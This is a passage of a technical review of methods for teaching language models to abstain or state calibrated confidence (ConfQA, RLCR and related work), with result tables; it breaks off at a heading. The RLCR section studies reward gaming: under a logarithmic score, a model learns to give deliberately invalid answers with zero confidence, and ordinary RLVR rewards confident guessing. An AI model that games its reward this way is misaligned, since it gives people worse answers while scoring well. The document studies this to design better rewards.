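*ConfRAG* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for supervised training. It trains a model with a method called ConfQA and uses the model's abstentions to decide when to search. Search can recover some of the answers lost to false abstention, but the results for ConfQA alone show how well the abstention transfers.

The training data are 3,000 questions from DBpedia, a large database of facts about people, places and works. Each question asks for a single fact, such as who directed a film. A thousand questions are about popular subjects, a thousand are about obscure ones, and the rest fall in between. Llama 3.1 70B answers each question, and a larger Llama model checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, "I am unsure about the answer" becomes the training target. Each training prompt also includes the instruction "Answer only if you are confident." One pass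 through the data is enough. In a trial with 27,000 questions, about 100 training steps worked best, and more could cause overfitting.

Huang and colleagues tested the model on 600 questions from the film database IMDB, on SimpleQA, and on 642 questions from CRAG, which covers areas such as finance and sports and includes some questions that need reasoning. They compared ConfQA with R-Tuning and *IDK tuning* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024). IDK tuning also replaces wrong answers with an admission of ignorance, but it counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly with some consistency, which in this comparison meant at least four times out of five.

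Each cell below gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, and the accuracy among attempted answers calculated from those two percentages. All rows except the first use the "confident" instruction at test time.

| Method | IMDB | SimpleQA | CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no instruction | 44.8 / 21.0 / 68% | 20.0 / 35.9 / 36% | 58.7 / 25.7 / 70% |
| Original model | 40.7 / 23.2 / 64% | 16.8 / 35.2 / 32% | 57.5 / 20.2 / 74% |
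| R-Tuning on MMLU | 28.2 / 11.3 / 71% | 5.8 / 9.1 / 39% | 31.3 / 12.1 / 72% |
| R-Tuning on DBpedia | 25.3 / 4.5 / 85% | 3.7 / 13.0 / 22% | 31.6 / 13.4 / 70% |
| IDK tuning on DBpedia | 22.0 / 1.0 / 96% | 0.6 / 0.2 / 75% | 20.7 / 1.1 / 95% |
| ConfQA | 32.5 / 4.2 / 89% | 4.9 / 2.1 / 70% | 39.4 / 4.4 / 90% |

On SimpleQA, ConfQA cut wrong answers from 35.9% to 2.1%, but right answers fell from 20.0% to 4.9%. Accuracy among attempted answers rose from 36% to 70%, so the model was selective, declining more of the questions it would have got wrong than of those it would have got right. It was also selective on IMDB and CRAG, though it hadn't trained on either.

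On CRAG, training cut wrong answers by 21.3 points but also cut right answers by 19.3 points. If a wrong answer counts against the model as much as a right one counts for it, this is only a small gain, and giving the original model the instruction without training did better. Right answers minus wrong ones came to 37.2 with the instruction alone and 35.0 after training. Training is more attractive where wrong answers do more harm, because the instruction alone still left 20.2% of the answers wrong.

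IDK tuning was more accurate than ConfQA when it answered, but it attempted only half as many CRAG questions and less than 1% of SimpleQA questions. Its stricter definition of a known question seems mainly to have raised the threshold for answering. R-Tuning made the model more cautious but not much better at choosing which SimpleQA or CRAG questions to answer.

The original model's stated confidence would not have been much use for a comparison at equal abstention rates, since the model was right only 33% of the time on CRAG when it gave 80% confidence. Agreement among repeated answers might have been better. When Huang and colleagues asked models the same question 20 times, the share of answers that agreed matched accuracy more closely than stated confidence did. They do not compare ConfQA with a threshold based on this agreement, so it is unclear how much the training improves on what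 repeated sampling already provides.

The method is more limited in smaller models. The same training cut Qwen 2.5 7B's wrong answers from 74.5% of SimpleQA questions to 13.1%. But its accuracy among attempted answers rose only from 5% to 6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. On CRAG, where it could answer more questions correctly, this accuracy rose from 32% to 56%.

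### Why ConfQA transferred

Huang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the instruction and to the use of single facts. They argue that questions like those in MMLU mix recall with reasoning, so a wrong answer is a less clear signal of what the model knows. But R-Tuning on MMLU led to fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than R-Tuning on DBpedia, both with the instruction (9.1% against 13.0%) and without it (41.7% against 64.0%). Their main comparison seems to show the opposite because they measured MMLU without the instruction, where R-Tuning raised wrong answers to 41.7%, and DBpedia with it, where R-Tuning cut them to 13.0%.

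A better test applied ConfQA's own method to 3,000 MMLU questions. With the instruction, the resulting model attempted only 7% of CRAG questions and got 96% of those right, while the model trained on DBpedia attempted 44% and got 90% right. The MMLU-trained model may have a higher threshold for answering, so this result doesn't show that mixed questions teach a model less about its own knowledge. MMLU is also multiple choice, while the test questions ask for short written answers, so the benefit of DBpedia may come from matching the test format rather than from asking about single facts.

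ParaRel also consists of single facts about people and places, yet R-Tuning on it transferred badly to TriviaQA and SciQ, so training on single facts is evidently not enough to ensure transfer.

The experiments provide little evidence about the value of varied training data. DBpedia covers many subjects in one simple format, and MMLU covers 57 subjects but made the model far more cautious. Adding 10,000 general training examples to ConfQA's data reduced right answers on CRAG from 39.4% to 22.4% and wrong ones from 4.4% to 3.1%, which also looks like a higher threshold for answering. Kamath and colleagues found that adding a second dataset helped their calibrator on a third, but no comparison here varies the number of sources while holding the format and amount of data fixed.

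ConfQA may have transferred to new domains partly by learning to abstain on obscure subjects. The trained model abstained most on obscure subjects and least on famous ones, including on IMDB and CRAG. Obscurity is a useful cue in almost any field because models usually know less about obscure subjects. It can't explain all of the abstention, because ConfQA also abstained on 93% of SimpleQA questions, which often ask for small details about fairly well-known subjects, such as the month in which a Windows service pack came out. Training only on famous subjects would show how much the mix of famous and obscure subjects matters, but Huang and colleagues did not try it.

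The instruction has the clearest effect. Without it at test time, ConfQA got 17.3% of SimpleQA questions right and 26.8% wrong, or 39% accuracy among attempted answers, compared with 36% for the original model. On CRAG, the difference was only one point. Most of the trained behavior therefore appears only when the instruction is present. The same instruction hardly changed the original model's behavior on SimpleQA, so training seems to have taught the model to follow it. The instruction also matters during training. A model trained without it and tested with it reached 46% accuracy among attempted SimpleQA answers, compared with 70% for ConfQA.

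A developer who controls the system prompt can include the instruction in every conversation, so this dependence need not be a serious problem in a product. But it makes ConfQA weak evidence for a general habit of admitting ignorance. In long-form tests without the instruction, the model attempted nearly every request except for some biographies.

It also matters what answers the model is trained to give to questions it doesn't know. As a control, Huang and colleagues trained the model on the correct answers to all 3,000 questions, including those it had answered wrong. Wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 35.9% to 78.5% without the instruction, as the model almost stopped abstaining. R-Tuning also trains on correct answers that the model does not know, but labels them "unsure". Huang and colleagues suspect that this confuses the model, which would help explain the 64.0% of wrong answers after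 R-Tuning on DBpedia. ConfQA and IDK tuning avoid the problem by replacing those answers.

### Tracing abstention to individual training examples

Developers usually add abstention examples to a much larger general dataset, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tested which examples in such a dataset are worth changing. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 data. They then used *influence functions* to estimate how giving a training example slightly more weight would affect abstention on 300 separate questions. Most of these questions had no known answer or rested on a false premise.

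For each model, they selected the 1,600 examples estimated to encourage abstention most and the 1,600 estimated to discourage it most. Deleting either group or doubling its weight had no consistent effect. Keeping the questions but replacing the responses with varied statements that the model could not answer worked much better. The table gives recall and precision on a shortened version of AbstentionBench after retraining.

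| Model | No rewriting | 1,600 random examples | 1,600 "encouraging" examples | 1,600 "discouraging" examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.35 / 0.66 | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.49 / 0.62 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.48 / 0.67 | 0.56 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.42 / 0.73 | 0.47 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.49 / 0.72 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.47 / 0.77 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.60 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.68 |

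Changing 2.5% of the data raised recall by up to 21 points, and the choice of examples mattered. Many of the selected examples had questions that were hard or impossible to answer. One question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original response confidently compared them. Rewriting such a response removes an example of guessing and adds an example of abstaining. Precision fell in every model, so the training also caused some false abstention, though accuracy on the benchmark changed little.

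The selection of examples partly transferred between models. In the training data of the other three models, rewriting examples chosen using the smallest model generally still worked better than rewriting random ones. This could let a developer avoid repeating a compute-intensive calculation on a large model.

Transfer to other reasons for abstaining was weaker. The gains were largest on questions with unknown answers and false premises, the two types used to select the examples. On questions with missing context, the selected examples had no consistent advantage over random ones and often did worse. Rewriting random examples produced smaller but more even gains across reasons for abstaining. A developer who wants a model to abstain when context is missing should therefore also use such questions to select the examples to rewrite.

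## Supervised training to state numeric confidence

A model that can only say "I am unsure" uses a confidence threshold it learned in training, which the user can't change. If it states a number such as 30% or 80% instead, the user can set a threshold for each use. To train a model to do this, the developer has to decide where the confidence numbers in the training examples come from.

### Two early experiments

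Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to state a percentage confidence after each answer. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, grouped into types by operation, number of digits and format. GPT-3 answered 100 problems of each type, and they used its accuracy on that type as the confidence label for all 100. They then tested the trained model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208.

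The table compares the stated numbers with three alternatives. Each cell gives the Brier score and the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and lower is better for both.

| Source of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 / 0.164 | 0.155 / 0.190 |
| Probability of "true" after the answer, after training | 0.337 / 0.384 | 0.117 / 0.071 |
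| Probability of the answer itself, no training | 0.374 / 0.337 | 0.104 / 0.094 |
| One fixed number for every answer | 0.341 / 0.311 | 0.153 / 0.085 |

GPT-3's stated confidences were clearly the best on questions with several right answers, but no better than a fixed number on multiplication and division. GPT-3 was still underconfident on the questions with several right answers because it had partly learned how hard the training set was. Its median accuracy was only 21% on the training problems, compared with 65% on those questions.

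Lin and colleagues also found that 50 examples in the prompt worked nearly as well as fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning mainly taught GPT-3 to report information it already had. They chose supervised training because it was easy to run through OpenAI's interface, though they considered reinforcement learning with a calibration reward more principled.

Two months later, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. The model gave its prediction through an added numerical output rather than in words. They derived the training labels from 30 sampled answers to each TriviaQA question. They compared this model with one trained on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and predicting the last word of a story passage (LAMBADA). Neither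 model was trained on the math problems in GSM8K. The table gives both models' scores.

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
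| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model could separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't on every new task, though only weakly on some. Its calibration was much worse. On arithmetic it separated the questions even better than on trivia, yet its Brier score was worse. On LAMBADA it gave low confidence to nearly every item, and always stating 50% confidence would have produced a better Brier score (0.25).

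Training on four tasks improved both scores on GSM8K, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident on that benchmark. The extra tasks included arithmetic, which is closer to GSM8K than trivia is, so the gain could come from this similarity as much as from the variety of training tasks.

The model's predictions also changed when the prompt included relevant information, although it had trained only on questions without added context. It predicted an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The prediction rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

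### How many graded examples are needed

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to judge whether a proposed answer to a question is right. Because grading answers is expensive in fields that need an expert, they varied the number of graded answers used for training, up to about 20,000 from 16 datasets. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to "yes", so again the model does not write the number itself.

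Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat prompting and repeated sampling on an open-ended version of MMLU, which was not among the 16 datasets. It was nearly as useful as training on 20,000, and the gains from more data shrank after about 5,000. The training also transferred between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, though transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended was harder. On SelfAware, it lowered confidence on unanswerable questions.

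Kapoor and colleagues also tested three models on 62 easy programming problems, with no code in the training data. AUROC rose by 19 to 23 points in all three. ECE fell from 0.70 to 0.21 in Mistral 7B but rose slightly in the other two, from 0.41 to 0.46 in Llama 2 7B and from 0.53 to 0.56 in Mistral 7B Instruct. The test is small, and Llama solved only two of the problems, so its AUROC is very uncertain. Still, as in the earlier result, discrimination improved on an unfamiliar task but calibration was unreliable.

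### From ten samples to a confidence target

Arithmetic problems fall into neat types that can share a label, but most questions do not. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, gave each question its own label by using the model's agreement with itself:

1. The model answers the question ten times. The share of answers that match the most common one is the *consistency score*. For trivia, another language model first groups answers that mean the same thing.
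2. The researchers calculate how often the most common answer is right among all questions in the dataset with that score. This accuracy becomes the target confidence.
3. They add a random amount of up to five percentage points in either direction.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to give its most common answer, followed by the target.

One multiple-choice question in Steyvers and colleagues' data asks what produces the colors in a soap bubble, and the right answer is interference. Suppose the model chooses interference eight times and refraction twice, for a consistency score of 0.8. They give 35% as an example of how often the model might be right at this score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. If the random amount added to this is +2 points, the training target is the letter for interference with a confidence of 0.37.

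If the model had chosen refraction eight times, the target would have been refraction, also with a confidence of about 0.35. The answer key affects the target only through average accuracy at each level of agreement, so the training doesn't teach the model which of its firm beliefs are false. It also doesn't teach new facts, and accuracy stayed about the same in most tests.

*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) instead uses the share of sampled answers that are correct, which would give 80% if eight of ten samples chose interference and 20% if two did. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) is closer to the method of Steyvers and colleagues, since it also estimates uncertainty from repeated samples, adjusts the estimate to match accuracy, and then fine-tunes the model to state it.

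The second step affects calibration but not discrimination. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on raw consistency scores instead, AUROC on familiar subjects hardly changed, but ECE rose from 0.04–0.08 to 0.25–0.40. The random amounts in the third step had little effect on either measure, but they made the model use 81 different confidence values on TriviaQA instead of 12.

The training data also need enough low confidence targets. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The model was right all ten times on 48% of the questions and never right on 36%. Cacioli first kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training on errors. That left almost only high targets, and AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

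Training on all 2,000 questions raised AUROC to 0.77 on new trivia questions, but the model almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its trivia accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. On MMLU, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.62. This is weak evidence of transfer because the answer format also changed and measured accuracy rose from 54% to 77%. Cacioli planned only the first version in advance and describes the second as exploratory.

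### Transfer to new subjects

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 2,000 from GSM8K and 800 from TriviaQA. The next table gives results on other questions from the same datasets, before and after training on all three datasets together.

| Familiar dataset | GPT-4.1-mini AUROC | GPT-4.1-mini ECE | Llama 3.1 70B AUROC | Llama 3.1 70B ECE |
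|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.51 → 0.71 | 0.54 → 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.62 → 0.84 | 0.66 → 0.05 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.27 → 0.08 |

The fall in ECE is larger than it would have been on the full datasets. To include enough low targets, the researchers removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed from both the training and test sets. This cut GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 54% to about 30%. The untrained model still stated about 90% confidence, so its ECE was 0.61. With the same confidence on the full dataset, the gap between its confidence and accuracy would have been closer to 0.37.

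The held-out datasets were TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medical cases, with options for "none of the above" and "I don't know") and LegalBench (legal reasoning).

| New dataset | GPT-4.1-mini AUROC | GPT-4.1-mini ECE | Llama 3.1 70B AUROC | Llama 3.1 70B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.08 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.54 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.09 |
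| LegalBench | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.34 → 0.08 |

Discrimination improved on every new dataset in both models, though usually by much less than on familiar ones. Calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on TruthfulQA, probably because the models had learned from hard questions how much confidence to state for a given level of agreement among their own answers. TruthfulQA has only two options per question and both models got about 80% right, so the same level of agreement probably warranted higher confidence there.

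Training on other data can give a different result on TruthfulQA. *ConfTuner* (2025) reports higher AUROC and lower ECE in three models trained on HotpotQA and tested on four other datasets, including TruthfulQA.

Training on a single dataset was less dependable. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on MMLU-Pro rose to 0.62 after training on GSM8K but only to 0.55 after training on TriviaQA. Training on GSM8K lowered its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.75 to 0.71. Training on TriviaQA also cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%, so a developer should check the model's accuracy as well as its confidence.

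### From stating a number to comparing two questions

Steyvers and colleagues also gave the models pairs of questions and asked which one they were more likely to answer correctly. In training, the question with the higher consistency score counted as the correct choice. If the models use the same internal estimate of certainty for both tasks, training them to state numeric confidence should also help them compare questions, and vice versa.

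The table shows averages over the three held-out datasets, calculated from the published scores. "Stating" is the AUROC of the stated confidence. "Comparing" is the share of pairs in which the model picked the question with the higher consistency score. Chance is 0.5 for both.

| Training | GPT-4.1-mini: stating | GPT-4.1-mini: comparing | Llama 3.1 70B: stating | Llama 3.1 70B: comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
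| None | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Stating only | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Comparing only | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Each kind of training improved its own task on new subjects but, with some exceptions, did little or nothing for the other task. For example, training GPT-4.1-mini to state numeric confidence also made it better at choosing between two MetaMedQA questions. Among pairs in which it answered exactly one question correctly, it chose that question 74% of the time, up from 66% before training. The percentage fell on TruthfulQA, however, and Llama showed no similar gain on medical questions.

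When the subject changes, the model still writes an answer and then a number, and it can use the same cues to choose the number. Comparing two questions requires a different output, and the model has to choose between them before it answers either one. Comparison training also never shows the model a confidence number, so there was no reason to expect this training to improve calibration.

Joint training on both tasks improved stated confidence more than training on numbers alone did. For GPT-4.1-mini on MetaMedQA, AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.79 and ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.15. On LegalBench, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.66 and ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Llama also improved on both datasets, and its ECE on LegalBench fell from 0.08 to 0.03. But Llama's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell to 0.63, below the 0.66 it had before any training.

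These gains suggest that practice at comparing can help a model state its confidence, but joint training also supplied more examples. GPT-4.1-mini was better at comparing after joint training than after comparison training alone, while Llama was worse.

Two models are too few to tell which of these results is typical. The models were also trained on different services and for different numbers of passes through the data (ten for GPT-4.1-mini and five for Llama), so the difference in results may not come from the models themselves. The published confidence intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they don't show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

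### Is there a shared uncertainty signal?

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn to state confidence and to compare it as separate routines, and that joint training encourages partly shared representations. But transfer between the two tasks could also fail if a model had one shared signal from the start and needed separate training to express it as a number and as a choice. Behavior on the two tasks can't distinguish these explanations.

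Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) provide more direct evidence for a signal shared across subjects in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions, using a probe to read out the prediction. The predictions followed true accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions they followed how strongly the model favored one option, right or wrong.

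In one model trained and tested on different medical topics, the prediction correlated at 0.94 with this consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other datasets, but they learned to track accuracy later and only on questions similar to the training questions.

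This would explain why ranking by confidence transfers fairly well while calibration often doesn't. A model can assess how consistent its answers are on any subject, but how often a consistent answer is right varies between subjects. It also implies that a trained model may still give high confidence on an unfamiliar subject to an error it would repeat every time.

Much of what a model learns from confidence training may be how hard a question is or how plausible an answer looks, which another model can judge too. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, after training, was better than Llama 2 7B at predicting which of Llama's answers were right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that a model trained to judge many models' answers judges other models' answers as well as its own. However, Kadavath and colleagues found a small advantage for self-prediction. When only one of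 two models could answer a trivia question correctly, that model's average confidence was about six points higher than the other's.

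## Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

Supervised confidence training uses targets that developers compute from the model's answers before training begins. Reinforcement learning can instead compare each confidence the model states with whether the answer it just gave is correct. Several groups have tried this on models that reason before answering.

### Why rewarding only correct answers favors confident guessing

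Ordinary RLVR rewards only correct answers, so even an unlikely guess earns more on average than abstaining. If the model also states a confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't discourage the model from stating 100% confidence in a guess.

In practice, confidence also rises during training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with ordinary RLVR and tracked its confidence on problems from a 2024 math competition. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to over 98%, but the trained model solved only about 40% of the problems.

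### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards correctness. The second subtracts the Brier score for that answer.

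A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², or 2*q* − *q*², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

Misstating its confidence lowers the model's expected reward by (*q* − *p*)², so the best report is *q* = *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which is higher for answers more likely to be right, so the model also does best by giving its most probable answer. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

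| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

A model could also give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which always earns 0. Under RLCR an honest attempt is better, because its expected reward, *p*², is positive whenever the answer has any chance of being right.

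This guarantee requires a limit on the penalty for misplaced confidence. The logarithmic score, another common way to grade probabilities, has no such limit. It subtracts −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The best report is still *q* = *p*, but an honest attempt with *p* = 0.3 has an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The honest attempt earns more only when *p* is above about 0.65. A larger reward for correct answers would lower this cut-off but would not remove it.

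Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a small experiment in which a model had to predict the next random draw from five options, based on at most five earlier draws. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not collapse and was only slightly less accurate than the standard one (59.5% compared with 62.1%), although a reward for calibration alone did cause a collapse.

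*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reward as RLCR from a user's threshold for accepting answers. Suppose the user accepts an answer only if the model's stated confidence, *q*, is at least *t*. An accepted answer earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and abstaining earns 2*t* − 1, so answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right, *p*, is above *t*. Averaging over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives RLCR's reward of 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which trains the model for all thresholds at once. Wu and colleagues first tried putting a random threshold in each training prompt, but the model's abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold.

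### Training on HotpotQA and testing on six other datasets

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of background text. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six new datasets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GPQA, GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder math problems) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life). For comparison, they trained a separate 7B classifier to predict which of the RLVR model's answers were right.

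| Method | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | New datasets AUROC | New datasets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On the new datasets, RLCR roughly halved the base model's ECE, while ordinary RLVR raised it. But RLCR's ECE was still seven times as high there as on HotpotQA. Its AUROC was also lower on the new datasets than the 0.80 it reached on held-out HotpotQA questions prepared like the training data, with paragraphs missing. Compared with its AUROC on other HotpotQA questions, there seems to be almost no drop. The separate classifier came close to RLCR on ECE but was much worse at ranking answers.

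The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The next table compares the base model with RLCR on each one.

| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.81 → 0.34 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.49 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.49 → 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.51 → 0.73 | 0.37 → 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.52 → 0.74 | 0.22 → 0.20 |
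| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.62 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.30 |

Ranking improved on all six datasets, though only slightly on GPQA. Calibration was good on TriviaQA and poor on both the hardest and the easiest datasets. If the calibration errors on each dataset were mostly in one direction, the model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA, where it was right 12% of the time, and about 61% on CommonsenseQA, where it was right 91% of the time. Its confidence was lower on harder datasets, but by far too little. On CommonsenseQA, training made calibration worse because the base model's usual high confidence happened to suit an easy dataset.

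Two other models gave similar results. On the new datasets, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.48 to 0.20 in OLMo 2 7B and from 0.28 to 0.17 in Qwen3-8B. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.65 in OLMo 2 7B and from 0.59 to 0.71 in Qwen3-8B.

### Possible reasons for the transfer

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR's calibration transferred better than the other methods' did. Some of their experiments are relevant to these reasons, but none of the three has been established.

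Writing an analysis may help the model notice what could be wrong with its answer. Telling the trained model to skip the analysis raised its ECE on the new datasets from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the ordinary RLVR model for an analysis lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39. The analysis helps, but most of the improvement comes from the reward.

Confidence may also become more robust because it has to keep adapting as the model's accuracy changes during reinforcement learning. One comparison version started from the finished RLVR model and trained only the analysis and the confidence, which left accuracy nearly unchanged. Its AUROC on the new datasets was only 0.57. This fits the hypothesis, but the poor starting point could also explain the result, since the RLVR model stated almost total confidence in everything.

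The remaining suggestion is that a single model can use the same internal representations to answer a question and to judge the answer. The separate classifier had no access to the RLVR model's activations. A simple probe on those activations did even worse than the classifier (AUROC 0.53 on the new datasets), but the probe was a much weaker predictor than a full language model, so the comparison doesn't show whether sharing representations helps.

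### Training on math

Damani and colleagues also trained on 15,000 math problems and tested on five datasets from other subjects. RLCR's AUROC was 0.67 on math and 0.60 elsewhere, and its ECE was 0.10 on math and 0.25 elsewhere. The base model had an AUROC of 0.53 and an ECE of 0.45 on the other subjects, so training still helped, but it improved AUROC by only half as much as training on HotpotQA had. Good ranking in the training subject was a weak predictor of ranking elsewhere, since the separate classifier ranked math answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78, but had an AUROC of only 0.55 on the other subjects.

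A short supervised stage before RLCR, using 500 uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, raised AUROC on other subjects to 0.66 and lowered ECE to 0.18. But accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, but AUROC fell to 0.62 and ECE rose to 0.21. Some of the apparent gain may therefore have come from strange errors that were easy to spot.

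Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on math and tested it on SimpleQA's obscure facts, a larger change of subject. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 and a smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.82 to 0.46, while accuracy stayed at about 6%. They conclude that models can learn calibration separately from factual knowledge. The higher AUROC supports this, because lowering confidence equally on every question would not have changed it. The lower ECE is weaker evidence, because the model was nearly always wrong and almost any fall in confidence would have lowered it. The model still stated roughly 50% confidence on average.

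The training algorithm also trains a *critic*, a network that predicts the reward, and its prediction can serve as a confidence score. On very hard math problems, the critic was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence (0.06 compared with 0.18). On SimpleQA it was worse calibrated (0.67 compared with 0.46), though its ranking was slightly better (0.73 compared with 0.70).

### Replacing right and wrong with a smoother target

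RLCR compares the stated confidence with a single right-or-wrong outcome. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, use a continuous target. They sample several answers to each question and calculate an entropy, which is higher when the answers differ more in meaning. They use questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts entropy into a probability of error. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for stating an uncertainty close to that probability. The answers are fixed, so this training can't reduce accuracy.

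One study trained Qwen2.5-7B with an entropy reward on TriviaQA and Natural Questions and tested it on GSM8K. It trained another copy with a reward based only on the Brier score, without RLCR's reward for correctness. On GSM8K, both rewards gave an AUROC of 0.67, up from 0.54 for the untrained model. But ECE was 0.03 with the entropy reward and 0.33 with the Brier reward, compared with 0.32 before training. Asking the untrained model to reflect before stating its uncertainty gave an ECE of 0.22. On the trivia questions, the difference between the two rewards was much smaller, with an ECE of 0.07 for the entropy reward and 0.16 for the Brier reward.

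The two trained models thus ranked the math answers equally well but differed greatly in calibration. An ECE of 0.03 on a new subject is remarkable, but it comes from one model and one new dataset. The curve that converts entropy into error came from trivia questions and may have suited GSM8K by chance. Steyvers and colleagues also based their targets on agreement among sampled answers, but their models' calibration got worse on TruthfulQA.

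### CalibSFT

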